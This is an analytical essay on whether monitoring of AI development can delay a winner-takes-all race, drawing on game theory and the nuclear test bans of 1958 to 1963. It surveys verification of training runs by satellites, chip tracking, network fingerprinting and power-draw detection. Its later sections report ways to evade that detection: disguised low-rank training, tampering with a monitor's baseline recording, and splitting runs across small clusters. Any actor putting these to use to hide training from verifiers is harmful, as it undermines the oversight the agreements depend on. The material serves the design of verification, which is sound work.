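# Monitoring AI development: whether it delays a winner-takes-all race or moves the racing to the last stage

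## The race, the prize and the ways monitoring could slow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build it, and people in the field often call the contest a race. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible. Pacing means deliberately developing it more slowly, usually so that safety work can keep up. A pause is a temporary halt to all capability development. Monitoring means gathering information on a rival's computing power, capabilities or deployment, by any means from satellites to inspectors. Monitoring becomes verification when one party uses it to judge whether another is keeping to an agreed limit.

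Several of the people running the race say they want it slower. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should grow slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. But Rodriguez (2026) explained in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and take customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

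The obstacle is larger between states. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said of a deal with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). The case for monitoring depends on both Trump's point about the prize and Sacks's point about what each side can see.

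### Why each side races

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, modelled the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back (develop at a baseline rate) or race (accelerate at the expense of risk mitigation). The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, because it can still adopt the technology later. If either races, both lose c, which stands for the harm from loss of control over the AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers. If both countries move at the same rate, they have equal chances of winning. If only one races, the other still wins with probability x, which is less than one half.

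Abraham and colleagues use letters for these quantities. Some invented numbers make the game easier to follow: the winner gets 11, the loser gets 1, the catastrophe cost is 1 for each side, and a country that holds back against a racing rival wins one time in five. These numbers give the following expected payoffs, with Country 1's first in each cell.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
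|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| Country 1 races | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 5 by racing and 2 by holding back. Country 1 therefore does better by racing whatever Country 2 does. The same is true for Country 2, so both race and get 5, when both could have had 6 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950.

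The size of the prize decides whether the dilemma exists at all. In the general form, racing against a restrained rival pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the improvement in a country's odds multiplied by the gap between winning and losing. With the numbers above, it is 0.3 × 10 = 3, well over the cost of 1. If the total value stays at 12 but the winner gets 7 and the loser 5, the left side drops to 0.6. Racing against a restrained rival then brings 5.6 and holding back brings 6, so each country prefers restraint as long as the other shows it. With these odds and this cost, the dilemma arises only when the gap exceeds about 3.3. It comes from a winner-takes-all payoff, in which the first to reach the goal gets nearly all the value and the others little or nothing, and not from the total value of AI, however large.

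Even when the prize is shared, racing can be rational. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 4.4 by holding back and 5 by racing. The cost c doesn't affect this comparison because both countries bear the risk of catastrophe once either races, so Country 1 can only influence who wins. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable, which makes this a coordination game. Information alone can resolve it, because a country that sees its rival holding back has no reason to race.

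In the dilemma, the same information changes nothing, at least in a single round, because a payoff of 8 is still better than 6. Monitoring helps there only if somebody can act on what it reveals.

Some researchers doubt that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a similar table to describe the view they reject (3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing, and 4 for the racer and 0 for the other side when only one races). They argue that supporters of racing underrate the catastrophic risks and overrate the domination that victory would bring. In RAND's terms, c should be larger and A − B smaller. Either correction, if large enough, turns the dilemma into a coordination game.

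The odds are also disputed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. A leader that slows down therefore also slows a follower that copies it, and so gives up less than the RAND game implies. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they gave both countries the same payoffs and the same view of the risks, and that either assumption could be wrong. The question of whether AI is winner-takes-all belongs with the models of what rivals know about each other.

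### What a monitor can observe

Monitoring computing power means counting advanced chips, locating the data centres that house them and estimating how many operations go into training a model. Monitoring capabilities means measuring what a model can do, through tests or records of how much of a company's research its AI does. Monitoring deployment means observing who uses a model and for what, including company staff who use it to build its successor.

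A reading on one of these can be a poor guide to another. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower, better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have applied to it before the more capable o3. Counting operations has a similar weakness. Anthropic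 trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a ceiling at that level would not have restricted them.

Better measurements of capability exist inside the companies, but companies have reasons not to share them with rivals. The evaluation organisation METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. An inspector may therefore know a good deal that competitors don't when they decide whether to race.

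Monitoring of deployment tends to start late. In China, a company must complete certain security assessments and filings before launching a public generative AI service. Regulators can also examine the service's training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing right to be in the laboratory while a model is in training, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers can largely escape this scrutiny.

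### Three routes from monitoring to delay

The simplest route is procedural. Development has to wait while declarations, audits and waiting periods are completed. This can work even if a developer knows nothing about its rivals, but the delay may be small. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model (one at the level of the most advanced developer) for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the effect of such waits on how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. The delays were this short because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind. These results come from one model of an event that nobody has observed. Experience in China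 also suggests that the delay may be small. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that four years of detailed regulation there, including mandatory registration and testing of models, had not dramatically slowed innovation.

Conditional restraint, in which a party slows because it can see that its rival has slowed, could gain much more time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably cannot do it alone. Conditional restraint requires rivals to be able to see a slowdown, which they often can't when it is voluntary. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the sceptical personal blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside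 the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Even if Anthropic did what it announced, a rival has little evidence for deciding whether to match it. Similarly, a government that cannot see into its own AI industry cannot prove to another government that the industry is complying, a point that RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* treats as central to any agreement.

Sacks thinks the United States and China could not see enough of each other's AI development. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, expects the two countries to seek an emergency deal after a deadly AI accident, but he told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that no technology today could confirm with confidence that China had halted. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could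 make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide by working inside laboratories and data centres, questioning employees and examining the hardware. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who come from several countries including China, expect verification to widen the scope for cooperation, but they say the available methods vary in maturity and need testing.

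Triggered response relies on a threat. If two parties have agreed to hold back, either might attempt a breakout, a secret or sudden advance. A breakout looks less attractive, and may never happen, if that party expects the other to discover it and answer with renewed racing, sanctions or sabotage. The detection lag is the time between a change in a rival's behaviour and its discovery, and the response window is the time in which the breakout can still be answered before it becomes decisive. Monitoring that finds the breakout after the window has closed is too late to deter it. The threat also carries its own danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AGI race, since a state that believes its rival is about to gain complete dominance has a motive to attack. If the threatened response is renewed racing, carrying it out also ends the delay.

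### Why the last round matters

Conditional restraint and triggered response both assume the parties will interact again. Suppose the two countries play the game in the table three times and add up their payoffs, and both know the third round is the last.

No round follows round three, so neither country can be rewarded or punished later for what it does there. Each country therefore races and gets 5. In round two, both countries know that round three will bring racing whatever they do, so neither can win future restraint by holding back, and both race again. The same reasoning applies to round one. Each country finishes with 15, when three rounds of restraint would have given it 18. This reasoning is called backward induction, and it works just as well for a hundred rounds as for three.

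Restraint need not unravel when nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose that after every round there is a probability p of another, and that each country follows a strategy known as grim trigger, holding back until the other races once and then racing in every later round. A country that keeps holding back expects a total of 6/(1 − p). A country that races first gets 8 once and 5 in every round afterwards, for an expected total of 8 + 5p/(1 − p). Holding back is worth more whenever p is above two thirds, which means the game lasts more than three rounds on average. Two countries that expect slightly more than three rounds, without knowing the number, can therefore sustain a restraint that would unravel over a hundred rounds with a known end. But as Abraham and colleagues say in discussing repeated games, punishment works only where countries can detect that a rival is not cooperating.

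AGI does not fit this picture neatly, because it arrives once and ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore built another version in which p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. While they wait, the countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both hold back, D each if both race, and F for a country that races alone. If each country must fix its pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable when

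((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the numbers in the table, the square bracket equals 2. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, holding back must yield about 0.22 more per round than racing alone. At 50 per cent, it must yield 2 more. Both conditions are hard to meet, since a developer that races alone would normally expect to gain more in the meantime. Grim trigger relaxes the requirement. When p is close enough to 1, restraint holds as long as C is greater than D, which means only that mutual restraint must have a higher payoff than mutual racing. The RAND model's most precise result on the value of monitoring is that this easier condition is available only to countries that can observe each other.

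Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed throughout, so the figures for 10 and 50 per cent describe two different races rather than two stages of one race. Real competitors would revise their estimate as the technology advanced, and might come to believe that the last round was near. The result might be final-stage racing, in which competitors show restraint while the goal is distant and race when it is near. If rivals behave this way, does monitoring still make the whole race longer, or does it only keep them level until they all race at full speed in the last stage?

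## The nuclear test bans of 1958 to 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union twice restrained their nuclear arms race. In November 1958 they and Britain stopped all nuclear testing without a treaty or an agreed system of inspection, and this moratorium lasted almost three years. In August 1963 the same three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but permits them underground. Designers relied on test explosions to develop new warheads, so a halt to testing could slow the race if each side could tell whether the other had stopped.

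### A moratorium without inspectors

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the moratorium to public alarm about radioactive fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did too. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all carried out last-minute tests in September and October.

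The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* gives these counts for the two main rivals. The atmospheric figures include a few underwater explosions.

| Year | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
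| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |

The moratorium brought known American and Soviet tests to zero, but there was a rush of testing before it and a larger one after it. At the 1957 rate of 48 a year, the two countries would have carried out 288 tests from 1957 to 1962. They carried out 403, despite stopping for nearly half that time. The comparison is crude, because testing was already increasing before 1958 and a crisis over Berlin was under way when testing resumed. Still, a lasting reduction is hard to find in these numbers.

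### What the United States saw in 1961

Eisenhower's formal pledge ran out at the end of 1959, and from then on the American halt was voluntary. American intelligence could not tell whether the Soviet Union was observing its own. In July 1961, a group of scientists led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy that they did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret since 1958, according to the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*. They found some activity suspicious but equally compatible with other technical work, and said that American intelligence could have missed underground tests entirely.

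This uncertainty was already weakening American restraint. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, wrote in August that underground testing should resume as soon as it was politically expedient. According to Bundy's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kennedy said that month that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon". He hesitated mainly because of opinion at the United Nations.

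The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing. It announced its decision on 30 August 1961, Washington time, and exploded a bomb of about 150 kilotons on 1 September. American acoustic sensors detected the explosion almost immediately. In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7*, American analysts judged that work at the test sites had been going on for many months and that the decision to test probably came in late July. At a later meeting, recorded in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA said he thought that the logistics had begun in the spring of 1961 and the heavy build-up in the north in July. Design work had continued vigorously since 1958, because a ban on explosions did not stop it.

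Both accounts date from after the first explosion, but preparations for a test could sometimes be detected. Earlier in 1961, James Fisk had reported in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2* that intelligence sources had in the past alerted the American detection system to the general place and timing of Soviet test preparations. Such preparations were hard to interpret because getting a site ready broke no promise. Kennedy himself approved preparations in July for tests in 1962 or later. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the evening of the Soviet announcement says that American officials learned of it before the broadcast. Their recorded telephone calls about a reply all took place that same evening, so they probably had only hours of warning.

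The United States was slow to respond. Its first new test, held underground on 15 September, yielded only 2.6 kilotons, and it did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962. Kennedy was reluctant, and the country had dismantled most of its test facilities after 1958.

The United States kept its lead despite all this. At the end of 1961, American and British experts still believed that it had the overall advantage, and that the Soviet Union would need two or three years to overtake it if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. Panofsky's panel had estimated that even extensive secret testing would take three to four years to produce Soviet superiority. The United States could detect an atmospheric explosion almost immediately and had years to respond, so a surprise test would not have put it behind.

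### Three inspections or seven

Underground explosions were much harder to monitor, because it was often impossible to distinguish a small explosion from a small earthquake with distant instruments. Soon after the Geneva meeting, the US Air Force concluded from new test data that the problem was worse than the scientists there had thought. It also raised its estimate of how many Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. Soviet negotiators disputed the estimate, which was in fact far too high. The Air Force work was so secret that years passed before a re-evaluation found the error.

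A country might also muffle a test. Albert Latter, a scientist at RAND, calculated that an explosion inside a huge underground cavity would send out much weaker seismic waves. According to a 1959 briefing to Eisenhower, a 100-kiloton test muffled by a factor of 200 would register as half a kiloton. The physicist Robert Bacher was sceptical because a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, but he conceded that the theory had survived severe scrutiny.

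The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 it asked for about 20 visits a year, or one for every five unidentified tremors above a set magnitude. By 1962 it would accept eight to ten. By early 1963 it was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online publication on military strategy.

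A simplified calculation shows why governments could not use seismology to choose between these numbers. It assumes 100 unidentified tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors who choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three inspections then have a 27 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten, seven have a 53 per cent chance and 20 have a 90 per cent chance. For a single secret test, the chances are 3, 7 and 20 per cent. Intelligence could have improved the choice of sites, but Brown, who advised the American delegation in Geneva, thought an inspection itself had only a "very small" chance of success. Better seismology can reduce the number of unidentified tremors, but governments must still decide how much risk of undetected cheating to accept and judge how likely detection has to be before a rival is deterred. War on the Rocks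 accordingly treats both three and seven as political judgements about tolerable uncertainty.

Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had a different reason for keeping the number low. He suspected the inspectors would be spies, and he wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Kennedy was privately willing to accept five visits, but Khrushchev would not go above three, and he withdrew that offer in July 1963.

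Khrushchev proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could monitor the other without entering its territory. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty within days. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

### More tests after the treaty than before

The yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* add up to 568 American and Soviet tests through 1963 and 1,177 afterwards, all of the later ones underground. The United States had already carried out 132 underground tests by the end of 1963 and hardly changed pace, averaging about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. The Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests by then. Its total fell from 79 tests in 1962 to nine in 1964, and it averaged about 16 a year from 1964 to 1970. The treaty may have slowed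 Soviet testing for a time, but some decline was likely anyway after the very large series of 1961 and 1962, and the counts don't show how much of the drop was due to the treaty.

Fewer or more expensive tests do not necessarily slow weapons development. Panofsky's panel had predicted that restricting testing to underground sites would make some tests harder and more expensive but would not seriously limit the range of development tests. It expected the main loss to be certain high-altitude experiments relevant to missile defence, which it did not consider critical. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped weapons development by making underground tests routine. On this evidence, the treaty mostly redirected the race. Its clear success was in public health, because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, although France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere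 for years.

### Why the inspected side may refuse

Khrushchev's fear of inspectors is an example of what Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard as the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections that prove compliance also expose secrets that an enemy could use. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. If the monitoring state relies on its own spies, satellites and sensors, a deal can hold only when

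δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance of detecting it if it has not yet succeeded, and k is the programme's cost. G is the cheater's gain from success, measured against the punishment for cheating. S is the value the deal preserves by avoiding an arms race or war, and δ is a discount on the future, slightly below 1. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

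If δ is roughly 1, λ is 0.1, k is 0.5 and S is 5, the chance of detection must be at least 22 per cent when G, the prize for a successful breakout, is 20, and at least 67 per cent when G is 40. A winner-takes-all payoff therefore makes verification very demanding, because a larger prize requires much better monitoring.

Inspectors can raise τ, but they must not learn so much that their own government would do better by attacking, or by using what they found to arm, than by keeping the deal. The model therefore has a minimum level of openness, at which cheating is no longer worthwhile, and a maximum, above which openness is too dangerous. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum and the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

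Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several arms races. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies, because checking those limits would have required inspectors. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. At one factory they used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Partial Test Ban Treaty also fits. It banned atmospheric tests, which could be detected well enough from a distance, but not underground tests, which needed inspections that the Soviet Union thought would reveal too much.

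The trade-off does not fully explain the test ban. In April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the country could preserve its superiority only by testing energetically in all environments, an objection that perfect inspections would not have removed. By 2003, remote instruments could detect explosions above one kiloton in any environment with high probability, yet the comprehensive ban that countries signed in 1996 has still not entered into force, and the United States has never ratified it.

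War on the Rocks applies the trade-off to AI and argues that improving one part of verification can worsen another. Better analysis of data from a rival's chips might expose a prohibited training run, but it might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power. The monitored side then has a reason to release less data, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use the resulting uncertainty to demand even more intrusive checks. Something similar happened in the test-ban talks. In 1962, better seismic research showed that fewer earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Americans had thought. Soviet negotiators argued that inspections were now unnecessary, while American officials still insisted on them.

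### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear race was not winner-takes-all. The United States tested a bomb four years before the Soviet Union but could not prevent it from building its own arsenal. Panofsky's panel expected the two countries to approach the same level of warhead technology if both resumed testing. Either could fall behind for a year or two and still deter the other, which made restraint relatively safe. War on the Rocks therefore borrows the methods of arms control for AI but not its strategic assumptions, because restraint may not be as safe in a race that might end in a lasting monopoly.

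An atmospheric test could also be heard from far away. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express in September 2026, points out that a data centre training its own successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. In this respect AI development is more like the underground tests that the treaty left out. Monitors may have to go inside to find out what a data centre is doing, and the same building may hold commercial and military secrets.

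## Declaring and inspecting large training runs

Training a large AI model uses thousands of chips for weeks, which gives a rival time to notice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a War on the Rocks article, sketches an agreement between the United States and China that would use this time. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations on the chips the agreement covers. A run of that size would violate the agreement unless its developer had declared it and opened it to monitoring.

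National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show whether anyone has altered them. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

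The agreement lets either country train as large a model as it likes if the other knows about it, so the declaration itself delays very little. Any delay would come indirectly, because a government that can see no giant run under way in the other country has less reason to rush its own, and one that sees a run begin has time to respond. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If the winner does take nearly everything, the leader gains little by giving warning and has no incentive to join.

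Other proposals would use the same methods to enforce a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for controlling AI hardware. Four of them would make training illegal above a set number of operations, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold range.

### What an inspector could use

| Evidence | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are and roughly how much computing power they hold | Works for large sites |
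| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they are | Researchers have partial counts; chips that prove their own location are a proposal |
| Company logs | Which jobs ran | Companies already keep them; foreign inspectors would need access |
| Network records | Whether declared work matches the data that entered and left | A design, and a pilot under construction |
| Attestation by the chip | What the chip has computed | Research |
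| Workload checks | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Laboratory tests |

The research organisation Epoch AI already uses satellite images to follow a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a coloured smear on a building's cooling fans shows that they are turning, which is one sign that the building is operating. In March 2026, water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that one building was still running. Another building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane stood over it. By August, three buildings were in operation. Epoch AI put their combined capacity at 170 megawatts (MW) and their computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, up from 19,000 in March. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that such estimates also draw on permits and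 company disclosures.

These images show capacity but show little about how it is used. They may also come too late. Epoch AI's timeline shows one building unfinished on 12 May and operating on 18 August. If its chips ran at a third of their rated speed for 8-bit calculations, that building alone could complete 10^26 operations in about 44 days, so a whole training run could fit between the two dates.

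Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s. They cite an image classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a small building, but a 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. Electricity records have a similar limit, because a small data centre uses no more power than many ordinary businesses.

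The 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But it also assumes that nobody is hiding clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 10,000 running at a third of its rated speed would need about six months for 10^26 operations and less than two days for 10^24.

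Inspectors could count chips instead of searching for buildings, and the concentrated supply chain makes counting easier. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Under an agreement, inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Chips already sold are the harder problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were in one place and each matched an H100, they could complete 10^26 operations in under three weeks. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent of the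 total in specific buildings.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could immediately use simple methods, such as counting chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to require new chips to prove their location before they will function, though that would not help with chips already in use.

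### Checking what the chips are doing

Much of the evidence already exists inside known laboratories. AI Frontiers points out that AI companies constantly save logs of their experiments and computing jobs, and that most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Its proposal for "whole-lab inspection" would give American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to these logging and monitoring systems, code and internal messages. They could use AI to search the material.

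This kind of inspection needs no new technology, but it would expose nearly everything a company knows. AI Frontiers argues that spies and departing employees already carry those secrets to rivals, so inspection would give rivals little they couldn't already get. That argument addresses concerns about commercial secrets better than concerns about military ones, because the same data centre may also serve the armed forces.

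Several research groups are therefore trying to build checks that reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would compute a hash of all the data that passes through, which is a short fingerprint that anyone holding the data can recompute but that does not reveal the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and an optical splitter would let the operator confirm that nothing else was leaking out.

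Later the inspector would choose some hashes at random. The operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work without showing it to the inspector. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. Each extra check adds little burden, so the inspector can make thousands, whereas the test-ban negotiators argued over single-figure numbers of visits because each was an intrusion.

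The device is meant to stop the operator from sending out the results of a secret training run unnoticed, but it would not prevent the run itself. It works only if physical monitoring rules out other ways of sending data, such as a hidden transmitter. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification and expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot on one rack of chips. The pilot combines network taps with recomputation, in which a checker repeats a declared job to see whether the results match. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat such mechanisms.

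Attestation would move the record-keeping into the chip. The chip would use a secret key to sign a statement of what it had computed, and an inspector could check the signature without seeing the model or the training data. However, the state being inspected holds the chip and could try to extract the key, and the state that designed the chip might have hidden something in it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for checking a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their own design avoids the problem by not requiring a processor that both sides trust.

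An inspector can also measure a chip's electricity use from outside. In training, a model repeatedly processes a batch of data and then updates its parameters, and this cycle leaves a pattern in the current. Inference, which means running a finished model, leaves a different pattern. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) used the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 to separate training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that chips already produce about themselves to separate training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy on nine types of chip.

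Both studies then tested disguised training. Most disguises failed, but a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, which changes only a small set of added parameters, reduced detection to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. In Gargiulo's, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, but a second test for individual parameter updates raised it back to at least 98 per cent. Developers use low-rank adaptation to adjust an existing model, so this weakness matters less for a large run that builds a new one.

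A detector trained on examples of forbidden training may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded the current of an H200 GPU during its declared work and set a monitor to flag any current that looked different. In a day of recordings, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

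The weak point is the original recording, part of which sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows in that part, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still raised no alarm on declared work, so an inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment also used only one chip and a very small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. Still, detecting training within seconds would leave almost all of a several-week run to respond, which satellite images cannot guarantee.

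Turning these parts into a working system could take years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) judged that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. Daley's historical comparison suggests it could take longer, since an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the methods behind the verification system of the 1996 nuclear test ban.

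### What a count of operations misses

A developer could divide a large run among many small sites. Ten clusters of 1,000 H100s each have the same raw capacity as one cluster of 10,000, but each is about a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect. Slow connections between sites waste some of that capacity, but Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the waste. An agreement could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise that traffic. It could also extend monitoring to smaller clusters, which would make the system more costly and intrusive.

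Some gains in capability need no large training run. Reasoning models can do better on hard problems by computing for longer before they answer, and this counts as inference rather than training. Daley accepts this and describes training compute as a useful near-term warning sign that will have to change as the technology does.

Better algorithms defeat a cap on computation without any cheating. Suppose an agreement did set a ceiling, and that reaching some capability took 36 times more operations than it allowed. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. After one year, the developer is short by a factor of six. After two years, it can reach the capability without exceeding the cap. In general,

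delay in years = log(shortfall) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency).

Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain from threefold to sixtyfold. The same cap would cause a delay of about three years and three months at the low end of that range and about ten and a half months at the high end. The formula also supports ChinaTalk's argument that American companies would lose less ground by giving up computing power than the size of the cut suggests. At a sixfold yearly gain, a developer that lost half its computing power would make up the difference in less than five months.

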